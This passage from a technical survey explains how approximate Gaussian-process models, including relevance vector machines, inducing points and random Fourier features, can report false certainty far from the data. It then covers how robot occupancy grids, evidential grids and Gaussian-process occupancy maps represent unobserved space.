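| 3 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.9999 |

An engineer who compared only the prediction errors of the two models would find no difference between them.

With more bumps, the prior variance still collapses, but further out. With eleven such bumps at −5, −4, …, 5, it is about 1.77 in the middle of the row, but at x = 8 it is again 0.0001. Covering ten input variables at the same spacing would take 11¹⁰ bumps, about 26 billion. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela (2005), in *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation*, show that in the limit of infinitely many evenly spaced bumps along the whole line, the sum becomes a squared-exponential kernel, whose variance is the same everywhere. The exact process therefore has a bump at every location, including those with no observations.

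### The relevance vector machine

The best-known model with this defect is the relevance vector machine, which Tipping introduced in *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine* (2001). It usually starts with one bump on each training input, and training fits a separate prior variance for each bump's weight by maximum likelihood. Most of these variances shrink to zero, which deletes their bumps. The training inputs whose bumps survive are the relevance vectors. When Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela trained the model on about 455 records of Boston house prices, an average of 27 bumps survived.

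Far from the relevance vectors, the predicted mean is zero and the only variance left comes from measurement noise. The model is most uncertain about the function close to the relevance vectors, which is the opposite of what its users need. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela conclude that nobody interested in the predictive variance should use this model.

Features that grow with distance don't solve the problem. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela tried log(1 + r²), where r is the distance from a training input, and the model still failed to become more uncertain away from the data. A model with m weights has only m degrees of freedom, and enough data will determine all the weights. In the straight-line model, whose features are 1 and x, two noise-free observations do this.

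Their repair adds one more bump at prediction time, centred on the test input itself. The variance at x increases by

e² / (α + s)

where 1/α is the prior variance of the new weight, e measures the part of the new bump's height at x that the old bumps cannot reproduce, and s measures how much the training data reveal about the new weight. Far from the data, e is close to 1 and s is close to 0, so the variance increases by almost the full 1/α. Close to the data, s is large and the increase is small.

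Maximum likelihood would be a poor way to choose α because a bump far from the data doesn't help fit any observation. Maximizing the likelihood would usually remove the bump, making the model falsely certain there again. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela instead set 1/α to the variance of the observed outputs. This is an assumption about the unseen region, as is the prior variance of an exact process.

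The repair loses much of the saving in computation. To make predictions, the original model needs only its M surviving bumps, and the work to compute a variance grows with M². The repaired model must keep all N training cases, and the work grows with MN. In an experiment with simulated robot-arm data, 252 bumps survived from 2,000 training cases, so each variance takes roughly 64,000 units of work for the original model, 504,000 for the repaired one and 4 million for an exact process.

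The next table gives the average squared error and the average negative log probability density at the true value. The second measure also penalises poor uncertainty estimates. Lower is better for both.

| Model | House prices, squared error | House prices, log penalty | Robot arm, squared error | Robot arm, log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance vector machine | 0.138 | 0.469 | 0.0043 | −1.22 |
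| With the extra bump | 0.135 | 0.408 | 0.0040 | −1.33 |
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.092 | 0.219 | 0.0024 | −1.74 |

The extra bump improved the log penalty on both tasks, but the exact process still scored much better. The test cases came from the same data sets as the training cases, so these scores are little evidence of how the models perform on inputs outside the training support. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela present the repaired model to demonstrate the cause and do not recommend it for practical use.

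The defect is harder to notice in classification. Both the mean and the variance of the latent function go to zero far from the bumps, so the predicted probability goes to 0.5, as it would with an exact process. But the latent variance is then low both in a region without data and at a well-observed boundary between classes, so it can no longer be used to tell them apart.

### Inducing points

Another family of approximations summarises the function by its values at m chosen locations, called inducing points. Under this approximation, the training data can affect a prediction only through these values.

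With one inducing point at x = 0 and the kernel from the table of variances above, the function is the sum of two independent parts. The first is u exp(−x²/2), where u is the function's value at the inducing point, and it has a prior variance of exp(−x²). The second is the part that u does not determine, and it has a variance of 1 − exp(−x²), so the two variances add up to 1 at every x.

The subset of regressors approximation drops the second part, which leaves exactly the one-bump model. The deterministic training conditional drops it for the training inputs but keeps it for the test inputs. Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen show that the two have identical means, but that the variance of the deterministic training conditional grows to the prior variance away from the inducing points. Two refinements, the fully independent training conditional and the partially independent training conditional,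 also model some of the leftover variance at the training inputs.

| Approximation | Variance far from the data and inducing points |
|---|---|
| Subset of regressors | Falls to zero |
| Deterministic training conditional | Returns to the prior |
| Fully independent training conditional | Returns to the prior |
| Partially independent training conditional | Returns to the prior |
| Nyström approximation | Returns to the prior, but can be negative at some inputs |

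The Nyström approximation can give negative variances because it mixes exact and approximate covariances that are inconsistent with each other. The deterministic training conditional has a milder inconsistency. The covariance of two function values depends on whether the inputs are training or test cases, so the model is not strictly a Gaussian process. All five methods need computation proportional to nm², so Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen see no computational reason to use the crudest ones.

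The methods that keep the prior variance can still misstate uncertainty, but they usually overstate it. For example, if the only inducing point is at x = 0, an observation at x = 3 has almost no effect on the model, so the variance there stays near 1. An inducing point in a region without data does not create false certainty either. *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors* (Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues, 2020) gives a general formula in which the prediction keeps its full prior variance if the data leave the values at the inducing points as uncertain as they were under the prior.

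### Random Fourier features

Random Fourier features are waves, which do not fade with distance. Wilson and colleagues write them as

φⱼ(x) = √(2/m) cos(θⱼx + τⱼ)

where τⱼ is a random phase and θⱼ is a random frequency from a distribution that the kernel determines. For the squared-exponential kernel this distribution is Gaussian. As m grows, the sum of the products φⱼ(x)φⱼ(x′) approaches the kernel, so the prior variance is about right at every x.

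The variance disappears only after the model observes data. For example, a model with the two features cos x and sin x, whose weights each have prior variance 1, has a prior variance of cos²x + sin²x = 1 everywhere. Noise-free observations at x = 0 and x = 0.5 determine both weights, so the variance drops to zero at every x, however far from the data. In general, m noise-free observations can determine m weights. With noisy observations, the variance still shrinks toward zero, but more slowly.

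Wang, Gehring and colleagues (2017) named this problem variance starvation in *Batched Large-scale Bayesian Optimization in High-dimensional Spaces*. They approximated a one-dimensional process with 1,000 Fourier features and placed all the observations between −10 and 0.5. Outside that interval, the confidence bounds were reasonable with 100 observations and worse with 1,000. With 5,000, the predicted standard deviation was tiny compared with the predicted mean. The means also became unreliable where there were no data, so the approximate model made wild predictions with high certainty. The exact process did not have this problem with the same 5,000 observations.

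Wang and colleagues place the danger at about the point where there are as many observations as features, but Wilson and colleagues found visible deterioration with 2,000 features and only 1,000 observations. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) says that a good approximation often needs many more features than observations, which removes the saving in computation. Wilson and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the shape of the posterior. Waves that run along the whole line represent the prior efficiently because its variance is the same everywhere, but they represent the posterior badly because it is certain in some places and uncertain in others.

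The choice of frequencies also matters. *Variational Fourier features for Gaussian processes* (2016) reports a small regression test in which 100 random features could not reproduce the exact process, while 100 features from its own non-random method matched it to numerical precision. The kernel in that test was hard to sample randomly because its frequencies have a heavy-tailed distribution. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (2020) describes a possible practical consequence. A program that learned to control a pendulum by favouring actions with uncertain outcomes did worse than simpler strategies when it used 1,296 random features, but not when it used 625 non-random ones. Variance starvation would explain the difference, though the experiment did not isolate it as the cause.

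Wilson and colleagues fix the problem by using the waves only for the prior. They draw a random function from the approximate prior, then add a correction, made of kernel bumps at the observed inputs, that moves the function to the observed values. If the drawn function has a value of 0.7 at x = 0, where the noise-free observation is 2, the correction is 1.3 exp(−x²/2), which adds 1.3 at x = 0 and only 0.01 at x = 3. Different draws corrected this way agree at the observation and differ at x = 3 as much as draws from the prior do. An exact correction again requires computation that grows with the cube of the number of observations, although the computer has to do it only once. Placing the bumps at inducing points instead requires less computation.

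The problem is still relevant to neural networks. Liu and colleagues replace a network's output layer with a Gaussian process, which they approximate with random features so that the model can learn from large data sets.

### Fictitious knots in spline networks

A model can also report false certainty if it computes uncertainty separately for each input variable. *Draining Fictitious Knots* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, 2026) reports this problem in DAREK, a method that computes a worst-case error bound for Kolmogorov–Arnold networks. Each connection in such a network applies a learned function of one variable, and the network adds up the results. The functions are splines, made of polynomial pieces that join at points called knots. DAREK takes its knots from a few selected training inputs.

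For a single spline, the bound on the interpolation error is zero at each knot and positive between knots. For several variables, the first layer's bound is the sum of the separate bounds, so it is zero wherever every coordinate is at a knot for that variable. Suppose the selected training inputs are (−1, 0) and (1, 2). The knots are at −1 and 1 for the first variable and at 0 and 2 for the second. The bound is therefore also zero at (−1, 2) and (1, 0), where there may be no data. Ataei and colleagues call such points fictitious knots. With 15 knots per variable and 100 variables, the grid has 15¹⁰⁰ points, about 4 × 10¹¹⁷, of which only 15 are selected training inputs.

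Because of these points, uncertainty is no longer guaranteed to rise with distance from the data. On a straight path from the nearest real knot to a fictitious one, the distance from the data keeps growing, but the bound must fall back to zero at the end.

To measure how often this happens, Ataei and colleagues sample test points and, at each one, compute the direction in which the reported uncertainty increases fastest. A point passes if this direction is within 90 degrees of the direction away from the nearest real knot. The share of points that pass is called the sampled distance awareness. Random directions would score about 50%.

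Their repair, called drainage, computes a second quantity that is zero at the real knots and rises in proportion to the distance from the nearest one. The repaired estimate is the larger of this quantity and the original bound everywhere outside a small box around each real knot. The network needs no retraining. Ataei and colleagues tested the repair with 5 knots on a function of two variables, and with 15 knots on locating faces in photographs, each reduced to 100 numbers.

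| Model | 2 variables | 100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| DAREK, one layer | 84.30% | 96.27% |
| DAREK, one layer, with drainage | 99.50% | 99.85% |
| DAREK, two layers | 87.25% | 95.67% |
| DAREK, two layers, with drainage | 99.75% | 98.36% |
| Ensemble of five networks, one layer | 44.85% | 52.09% |
| Ensemble of five networks, two layers | 52.68% | 50.15% |
| Gaussian process | 100.0% | 99.55% |

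The unrepaired method scored higher with 100 variables than with 2, even though nearly all of its grid points were fictitious with 100. Ataei and colleagues say the problem weakens the theoretical guarantee but need not have a large practical effect. They also warn that an average over sampled points can understate a failure concentrated in small regions.

The score does not measure the size of the uncertainty, and a model that reported the same uncertainty everywhere would score 100%, because a zero slope counts as a pass. In the test with two variables, the 1,000 training inputs were spread evenly over the same square as the test points. The score therefore shows whether uncertainty rises with distance from five selected training inputs, but does not test inputs outside the region covered by the training data.

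Drainage also builds in the property that the score measures, since it adds a term that rises with distance. The repaired estimate is never smaller than the original bound, so it remains valid wherever that bound was valid. But the engineer chooses the slope of the added term, and the empty regions contain no data to show whether it is too steep or too shallow.

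## How occupancy grids record that a place has not been observed

A Gaussian process spreads information from each observation to the surrounding region, and a poor approximation can spread it much too far. Most robot maps avoid this problem by not spreading information between locations. An occupancy grid divides space into cells and separately estimates the probability that each one contains something solid. A cell that no sensor has observed keeps its prior probability, even if the robot has observed every cell around it.

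*High Resolution Maps from Wide Angle Sonar* (Moravec and Elfes, 1985) introduced the method, now standard, for a robot with sonar sensors. *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (Berlenko and Krinkin, 2026) names three widely used open-source mapping packages that update their grids by the rule described below: GMapping, Google Cartographer and SLAM Toolbox.

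### From a sensor beam to a map

The method assumes that the robot's pose (its position and heading) is known. A laser scanner measures the distance to the first surface in some direction, and the software calculates where the beam ended from the pose, direction and distance. It then raises the probability of occupancy for the cell that contains the end point (a hit) and lowers it for every cell that the beam crossed on the way (a miss). With cells 10 cm wide, a beam that runs straight along a row of cells and ends after 3.05 m produces 30 misses and one hit. The software leaves the cells behind the surface unchanged.

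The updates are simplest in log-odds, L = log(p / (1 − p)), because Bayes' rule then becomes an addition:

L(new) = L(old) + L(reading) − L(prior)

Here L(reading) is the log-odds of occupancy given that reading alone. A prior of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so the software only has to add a fixed number for each hit or miss. *OctoMap* (Hornung, Wurm and colleagues, 2013) describes an open-source library for three-dimensional maps that adds 0.85 for a hit and −0.4 for a miss. Starting from 0.5, one hit gives a probability of 0.70 and one miss gives 0.40. The library is still in use, and ROS Index's *octomap repository* page lists it as maintained, with an update in August 2026.

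OctoMap also keeps each cell's log-odds between −2 and 3.5, which correspond to probabilities of 0.12 and 0.97. Without these limits, a cell that 20 beams had crossed would need 10 hits before the map showed it as probably occupied. With them, three hits are enough, so the map adapts quickly if someone leaves a trolley there.

A grid of 10,000 cells has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements of occupied and free cells, far too many to give each one a probability. The method therefore treats the cells as independent and stores 10,000 separate probabilities. This loses some of the information in a sonar reading. Moravec and Elfes's sensors covered a cone 30 degrees wide, so an echo from 3 m away meant that there was something on an arc about 1.6 m long and nothing nearer. The arc covers about 16 cells if each is 10 cm wide. If exactly one of them is occupied and all are equally likely, each has a probability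 of 1/16. Treated as independent, these probabilities imply a 36% chance that all 16 cells are empty, even though the sonar detected something there. Moravec and Elfes narrowed down the location by combining readings from several positions, since the empty part of one cone often overlaps the arc of another.

The method also treats successive readings as independent. Five scans from a parked robot count as much as five scans from different positions, although a glass door that lets the laser through once will probably do so every time. After the laser passes through five times, OctoMap's probability that the door's space is occupied is at its lower limit of 0.12.

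Errors in the robot's estimated pose can erase the record of what it has not seen. If the heading is wrong by 2 degrees, the far end of a 10 m beam lies about 35 cm from where the software places it, and the software marks cells near that end as free even though no beam has crossed them. *UNSEEN* (Faraci, Camurri and colleagues, 2026) calls OctoMap a de facto standard for robot navigation, but criticises it for assuming accurate poses and for updating only the cells on the beam's computed path, when an uncertain pose should also affect neighbouring cells.

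### One number for two situations

A cell that no beam has reached has log-odds of 0 and a probability of 0.50. A cell with one hit and two misses has log-odds of 0.85 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.05 and a probability of 0.51. A program that reads only the probability can hardly distinguish them, although the robot has no evidence about the first cell and conflicting evidence about the second. *A Simulation-based End-to-End Learning Framework for Evidential Occupancy Grid Mapping* (2021) lists this among the deficiencies of the standard method for vehicles, whose view other objects often block.

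Adding the readings together in a cell's log-odds loses the number of readings. Hornung and colleagues point out that if hits and misses have equal weight, the update amounts to counting them. The log-odds are then proportional to the number of hits minus the number of misses, so a value of zero could come from no readings or from a thousand, half of them hits.

The method assumes that a cell never changes, that its readings are independent, and that the sensor probabilities are right. Under these assumptions, the log-odds contain everything the readings reveal about occupancy, and the next hit would raise the log-odds of the observed and unobserved cells by the same amount. The history of readings matters because these assumptions often fail. One hit and two misses might come from a person who walked through the cell, a table leg that fills only part of it, or a beam that grazed an edge.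 More scans from the same position may never resolve such a case, whereas a single look into an unobserved cell is often enough to tell whether it is occupied.

The earliest grids stored two numbers per cell, one for evidence that it was empty and one for evidence that it was occupied. Both were zero for an unobserved cell and high for a cell with inconsistent readings, so the grid distinguished the two cases. Elfes's 1989 Bayesian version replaced the two numbers with a single probability, which can be the same in both cases. Several newer maps store a second number again in some form.

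### Leaving unknown cells out of the map

OctoMap has no entry for a cell that has not been observed. It keeps its cells in an octree, which starts with one large cube and divides it into eight smaller ones wherever more detail is needed. The software creates a cell only when a beam hits or crosses it. A cell with one hit and two misses has an entry with a probability of 0.51, which distinguishes it from an unobserved cell. In OctoMap's compact file format, a two-bit code marks each part of a cube as unknown, occupied, free or further divided. Some flat grids, which need an entry for every cell, use a special value such as −1 to mark unobserved cells.

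This repair takes few resources, but it only records whether a cell has any evidence. A single miss makes an unknown cell known and gives it an occupancy probability of 0.40, which counts as free if the planner's threshold is 0.5. The cell with conflicting readings, at 0.51, counts as occupied with that threshold and as free with a threshold of 0.8, and neither label shows the conflict.

The distinction between free and unobserved space can also disappear when a program reads the map at a coarser resolution. For navigation, OctoMap gives a large cube the highest log-odds of occupancy among its eight parts. Hornung and colleagues mention a more conservative option that also assigns unknown parts a positive probability of occupancy. Without a rule like this, a cube with one free part and seven unknown ones could appear free.

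### Counting hits and misses

A map can instead store the number of hits and misses for each cell. Suppose each cell reflects some unknown fraction of the beams that reach it. A Beta distribution with parameters α and β can describe what the robot knows about that fraction. Its mean is α / (α + β). If the robot starts with α = β = 1, every fraction is equally plausible at first. Each hit then adds 1 to α, and each miss adds 1 to β.

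The unobserved cell keeps α = β = 1, with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.29. The cell with one hit and two misses has α = 2 and β = 3, so its mean is 0.40 and its standard deviation is 0.20. With 100 hits and 100 misses, the mean would again be 0.50, but the standard deviation would be only 0.035. The standard deviation measures only epistemic uncertainty, so it can be small even when the result of each beam is random, as with a hedge that stops about half of the beams.

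The fraction of beams a cell reflects differs from the probability that the cell is occupied. After 100 hits and 200 misses, the Beta mean for that fraction is 0.33. OctoMap's increments, without limits on the log-odds, would give log-odds of 5 and an occupancy probability of 0.99, because OctoMap treats a hit as stronger evidence than a miss. A hedge that lets two thirds of the beams through can still stop a robot, so a planner that uses counts needs its own rule for when a cell is an obstacle.

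Berlenko and Krinkin tested a map that stored the number of observations along with the log-odds. It did no better than the ordinary map on any of their measures. This was almost inevitable, because the measures scored only the probabilities, which the count did not change.

The extra information is useful when a robot chooses its next action. In *MS-MEM* (Shi, Mücke and colleagues, 2026), a robot uses a map of a cluttered shelf to decide whether to change its viewpoint, push an object or pick one up. The map gives each small volume a Beta distribution for occupancy and a similar distribution for the type of object it contains. A trained network sets the parameters, so they are estimates and not literal counts. *MS-MEM* measures uncertainty about the type of object as the number of types divided by the sum of the type distribution's parameters. With two outcomes, the same formula gives 1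 for the unobserved cell above and 0.4 for the cell with one hit and two misses.

### Storing a mass for "unknown"

Evidential grids use Dempster-Shafer theory. Each cell has three belief masses that sum to 1: one for "occupied", one for "free" and one for "unknown", which is the belief not assigned to either of the other two. An unobserved cell has all its mass on "unknown".

Berlenko and Krinkin convert an ordinary sensor probability p into masses by assigning |2p − 1| to the state the reading supports ("occupied" or "free") and the rest to "unknown". With OctoMap's rounded probabilities, a hit (p = 0.7) assigns 0.4 to "occupied" and 0.6 to "unknown", and a miss (p = 0.4) assigns 0.2 to "free" and 0.8 to "unknown".

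Dempster's rule combines two sets of masses by multiplying every mass in one set by every mass in the other. The product of "free" and "unknown" counts as "free", and only the product of "unknown" with itself stays "unknown". Two misses therefore leave 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 on "unknown" and put 0.36 on "free". Adding the hit gives

occupied: 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.256

free: 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.216

unknown: 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.384

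contradiction: 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.144

The rule discards the contradiction and divides the other masses by their sum, 0.856. The cell ends with 0.30 for "occupied", 0.25 for "free" and 0.45 for "unknown", whereas the unobserved cell still has 0, 0 and 1. Bauer, Kuhnert and Eckstein (2020) explain in *Deep Inverse Sensor Models as Priors for evidential Occupancy Mapping* that this extra degree of freedom separates conflicting information from missing information. Like the credal sets described earlier, the masses also give a range for the probability of occupancy, which is 0.30 to 0.75 for the conflicting cell and 0 to 1 for the unobserved one.

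The next table shows how each representation records both cells, and adds a cell with much more conflicting evidence. The first row leaves out OctoMap's limits on the log-odds.

| Representation | Never observed | 1 hit, 2 misses | 10 hits, 20 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single probability | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Entry in OctoMap | None | Present | Present |
| Beta distribution, mean and standard deviation | 0.50, 0.29 | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.34, 0.08 |
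| Masses for occupied, free, unknown | 0, 0, 1 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.45 | 0.65, 0.34, 0.004 |

Berlenko and Krinkin prove that every informative reading reduces the mass on "unknown", whether or not it agrees with earlier readings. A high mass on "unknown" therefore means there is little evidence about the cell. It cannot reveal a moving object, although some researchers had hoped it would. The contradiction between readings, which Dempster's rule discards, is a better sign of movement, because a person who crosses a cell produces hits where there were misses before.

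Discarding the contradiction has been controversial since 1979, when Lotfi Zadeh showed that it can lead to strange conclusions if two sources disagree strongly. Yager's rule instead adds the contradiction to "unknown", which partly undoes the separation of conflict from ignorance. If the hit comes last in the example, the cell ends with 0.26 for "occupied", 0.22 for "free" and 0.53 for "unknown". In Berlenko and Krinkin's simulations, Yager's rule also made the boundaries between free and occupied space 24 to 31% less sharp than Dempster's rule did.

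Converting the masses to a single number for a planner brings the ambiguity back. The usual conversion adds half the mass on "unknown" to the mass on "occupied", which gives 0.52 for the cell with conflicting evidence and 0.50 for the unobserved cell. *A Random Finite Set Approach for Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps* (2016) uses this conversion in a system for tracking moving objects.

It is doubtful that evidential grids make better maps than ordinary occupancy grids. Berlenko and Krinkin argue that earlier comparisons chose the sensor settings for each method separately, so a single reading could have more influence in one map than in the other. In their simulation with several robots, the evidential map's boundaries were 12% sharper with unmatched settings, but 22% less sharp when the settings were matched so that a single reading gave the same probability in both maps. With matched settings,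 the ordinary grid classified 89.7% of the scored cells correctly in laser data from an Intel office, against 87.3% for the evidential grid. A different way of matching the settings reversed the result for boundary sharpness and Brier score in one simulation, so the ordinary grid's advantage depends partly on how the settings are matched. The advantage also made little practical difference to planning, since both methods had a 99.8% success rate on 500 random routes through one simulated map.

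These results do not test the main reason for assigning mass to "unknown". The comparison converted all masses to single probabilities and, on the laser data, scored only the 13 to 14% of grid cells that had at least three observations in a separate set of scans. Berlenko and Krinkin therefore restrict their conclusions to single probabilities.

### Whether 0.5 is calibrated

Most of the space in a typical building is free. If a tenth of the unobserved cells are occupied, a map that gives each of them a 0.5 probability of being occupied is badly miscalibrated on those cells. Its Brier score there is 0.50, while a forecast of 0.1 would score 0.18 on average.

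Counting the observed cells is not enough to estimate the right base rate, because the unobserved cells are not a random sample of the building. A laser stops at the first surface, so it never reaches the inside of a thick wall or a full cupboard. The share of occupied cells is therefore probably higher among unobserved cells than observed ones. The share among unobserved cells also depends on where the map ends, since a rectangular grid may include solid rock or an empty car park outside the building.

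A more realistic prior would not remove the ambiguity either. With a prior of 0.1, the unobserved cell has a probability of 0.100, and the cell with one hit and two misses has a probability of 0.105 if each reading shifts the log-odds by the same amount as before. The lower prior would also make unobserved cells look free. In a map that starts from 0.5, five misses reduce a cell's probability to 0.12. With a prior of 0.1, a cell that no beam has reached already has a lower probability than that, and a planner with a threshold of 0.5 would drive into it. The value 0.5 is useful mainly as a marker for missing data, and a map that stores "unknown" separately could use a realistic prior without this risk.

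Even correct probabilities for individual cells can give a wrong forecast for a route. Suppose that nine doors out of ten lead to a clear path 20 cells long, and that behind the tenth all 20 cells are solid wall. Each cell then has a 0.1 probability of being occupied. A planner that treats the cells as independent calculates the chance of a clear path as 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, when the true chance is 90%. With a prior of 0.5 for each cell, the calculated chance is about one in a million. Kernel-based maps and networks that predict unseen rooms use the relations between cells that an ordinary grid ignores.

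Calibration also fails by design for some observed cells. OctoMap never assigns an occupancy probability below 0.12, even to a cell that a thousand beams have crossed. In a building where nothing moves, far fewer than 12% of such cells would be occupied. Hornung and colleagues chose the probability limits by experiment to balance confidence against the ability to adapt to changes.

### What a planner does with unknown cells

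A planner can treat unknown cells as blocked, as free, or as passable at an extra cost. Hornung and colleagues favour treating them as blocked, arguing that a robot can plan a collision-free path only through areas that its sensors have covered and found free. *FARE* (Liao, Lv and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule in an exploration system tested in a 200 by 130 m building. The planner scatters possible stopping points over the known free space, connects each to its nearest neighbours and deletes every connection that crosses an occupied or unknown cell.

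Treating all unknown space as blocked can make a robot take long detours. Suppose a known route to the goal is 40 m long and an unobserved room might offer a 10 m shortcut. If the shortcut is blocked halfway, the robot has to turn back and take the known route, travelling 50 m in total. Trying the shortcut makes the journey shorter on average if the chance that it is clear exceeds 25%. A planner that treats unknown cells as free always tries it. A planner that multiplies distances through unknown space by a fixed factor tries it if the factor is below 4. The factor therefore takes the place of a probability that the space is clear, although engineers may set it without estimating one.

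The choice of route need not determine the risk of collision. A robot can plan through unknown space and still drive only as fast as lets it stop within the space it already knows to be free. For a speed v, a reaction time t and a braking deceleration a, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v² / 2a

With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1 m/s², a robot that can see 8 m of free space ahead may drive at up to 3.8 m/s. The limit falls to 1.8 m/s with 2 m of free space and to 0.8 m/s with 0.5 m, as at a blind corner. As the robot moves, new scans normally turn unknown cells into free ones, so it may not have to brake.

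This rule protects the robot only from stationary obstacles, since a person can step out of unknown space into a cell that the map shows as free. The rule also depends on the robot's estimate of its own position. Faraci and colleagues describe an earlier drone planner that explored more efficiently by choosing destinations it could reach with little change in velocity. At high speed it became prone to failure because its estimates of position and motion were poor.

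A robot that is mapping a building needs to head for unknown space. Brian Yamauchi proposed in 1997 that it should drive to frontiers, the places where known free space borders unknown space. At each frontier the robot scans, adds the readings to the map and looks for the next frontier. Liao and colleagues note that early systems, which went directly from one frontier to the next, were short-sighted. Their planner scores each possible stopping point by how many frontiers the robot could see from it, and a language model plans the longer route.

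Finding frontiers correctly depends on distinguishing cells with conflicting observations from cells with none. If a map labels every cell with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 as unknown, a cell with one hit and two misses beside a free corridor creates a false frontier, and the robot may keep returning to a place it has already scanned. OctoMap stores an entry for that cell, so it creates no frontier.

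Exploration usually ends when no frontiers remain, even if some space is still unknown. A closed door stops every beam, so the map shows a row of occupied cells between the free corridor and the unknown room. No free cell borders the room, so the robot finishes without looking for a way in. Boxes also block the view on the cluttered shelf that Shi and colleagues study. Their robot predicts how the map would change if it pushed or removed a box, and estimates how much the best view afterwards would reduce its uncertainty. It subtracts a penalty for disturbing objects it has already located, and moves a box only if that scores better than looking from another angle.

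## Inferring occupancy where no sensor beam has passed

An occupancy grid leaves a cell unknown even when there is strong indirect evidence about it. Suppose two laser beams end on the same flat wall, 1 m apart. A person would assume that the wall continues between the points, but the grid's cells there keep their prior probability. A map that relates neighbouring locations can infer that the wall continues, but it can also wrongly infer a wall across a doorway that both beams missed.

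### Gaussian-process occupancy maps

O'Callaghan and Ramos (2012), in *Gaussian process occupancy maps*, treat mapping as learning from labelled points. The end of each beam is a point with the label +1, for "occupied". The software also samples points along the beam, between the robot and the surface, and labels them −1, for "free". A Gaussian process with a prior mean of zero then gives a mean μ and a variance v at any location. A standard formula converts these into a probability:

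p(occupied) = Φ((αμ + β) / √(1 + α²v))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and α and β are constants. *Fast Gaussian Process Occupancy Maps* (Yuan, Kuang and Schwertfeger, 2018) uses α = 100 and β = 0, so the result is almost equal to Φ(μ/√v), the probability that the unknown function is above zero. As with other Gaussian-process classifiers, the probability is near 0.5 in unobserved places and on a well-observed border between free and occupied space, and only the variance distinguishes them.

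The length scale determines how large a gap the map fills. With a squared-exponential kernel, a length scale of 1 m, a prior variance of 1 and no noise, the point halfway between the two beam ends has an occupancy probability above 0.999. With a length scale of 0.3 m, the probability is 0.70. The model gives these probabilities whether the gap is a wall or a doorway.

The kernel also spreads information behind walls, where there are never free points to counteract it. For example, a single beam might end on a wall, with one free point 1 m in front of the wall and a kernel length scale of 1 m.

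| Distance behind the wall | Mean | Variance | Probability of occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1.42 | 0.15 | above 0.999 |
| 1 m | 1.20 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 2 m | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| 3 m | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

The function rises from −1 at the free point to +1 at the wall and, because it is smooth, keeps rising for some distance behind the wall. Without the free point, the probability of occupancy 1 m behind the wall would be only 0.78. With the jagged exponential kernel, it would be 0.65. Yuan and colleagues call such false occupied regions a design defect of the standard method.

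Le Gentil, Pradalier and Barfoot (2025), in *Towards Efficient Occupancy Mapping via Gaussian Process Latent Field Shaping*, avoid thick false walls by classifying space as free or unknown instead of free or occupied. "Occupied" is the infinitely thin border between free and unknown space, so the space behind a wall is unknown by definition.

### Cost and accuracy

Every beam adds several labelled points, and a Gaussian process's computation time grows with the cube of the number of points, so it soon becomes a problem. In *Continuous Occupancy Mapping with Integral Kernels*, O'Callaghan and Ramos replace the free points sampled along each beam with a single observation of the whole line segment. In *From Grids to Continuous Occupancy Maps through Area Kernels*, Vido and Ramos (2016) combine the readings in each small area into one observation, and report performance similar to that of earlier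 Gaussian-process maps in a fraction of the time.

Another approach builds a small map from each scan and merges it into the existing map. Ghaffari Jadidi, Valls Miro and Dissanayake (2017), in *Gaussian Process Autonomous Mapping and Exploration for Range Sensing Mobile Robots*, tested this on laser data from an Intel office. They also tried separate Gaussian processes for free and occupied points, since one kernel rarely suits both wide open areas and thin walls. They scored each map by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen occupied location has a higher predicted probability of occupancy than a randomly chosen free one.

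| Map | AUC | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy grid | 0.930 | 7 minutes |
| One Gaussian process | 0.944 | 102 minutes |
| Two Gaussian processes | 0.967 | 115 minutes |

The AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so it does not measure calibration. Ghaffari Jadidi and colleagues also had no complete ground truth. They could check only by eye the areas their maps had filled in, and the scores do not cover those areas.

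Merging maps can lower the variance without new evidence. Ghaffari Jadidi and colleagues add the precisions (1 divided by the variance) of the two maps. Both maps contain the same prior, so the full formula subtracts the prior's precision once so that it isn't counted twice. Their algorithm omits the subtraction, which is harmless if the prior variance is very large. But with a prior variance of 1, merging two maps that have no data about a location reduces its variance to 0.5. If 25 scans each produced the values in the row for 2 m behind the wall, merging them would reduce the variance to 0.04 and raise the probability from 0.63 to about 0.95, although no beam had gone there. *Gaussian Process Mapping of Uncertain Building Models with GMM as Prior* (Zou, Brenner and Sester, 2023) mentions unreliable predictions after repeated merging as a reason to use a different method.

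Yuan and colleagues' Fast-GPOM avoids much of this problem by not updating the space behind walls. They found that prediction took most of the time, because each scan supplied about 135 training points but required predictions for thousands of cells. Their program therefore marks the area well in front of the measured surfaces as free, runs the Gaussian process only in a band near the surfaces, and keeps the old values behind them.

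| Simulated map | Time per scan, standard | Time per scan, Fast-GPOM | AUC, standard | AUC, Fast-GPOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse obstacles | 1.95 s | 0.22 s | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Simple rooms | 0.28 s | 0.02 s | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| RoboCup arena | 1.74 s | 0.09 s | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Fast-GPOM was 9 to 20 times faster than the standard method. Yuan and colleagues also say that it made fewer wrong predictions in unknown space, but they show this in pictures and do not count the errors. The AUC is a poor substitute for that count because it excludes pixels that are unknown in the ground truth. The standard method even had a higher AUC in the simple rooms, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to false occupied areas outside the walls that happened to match the reference map.

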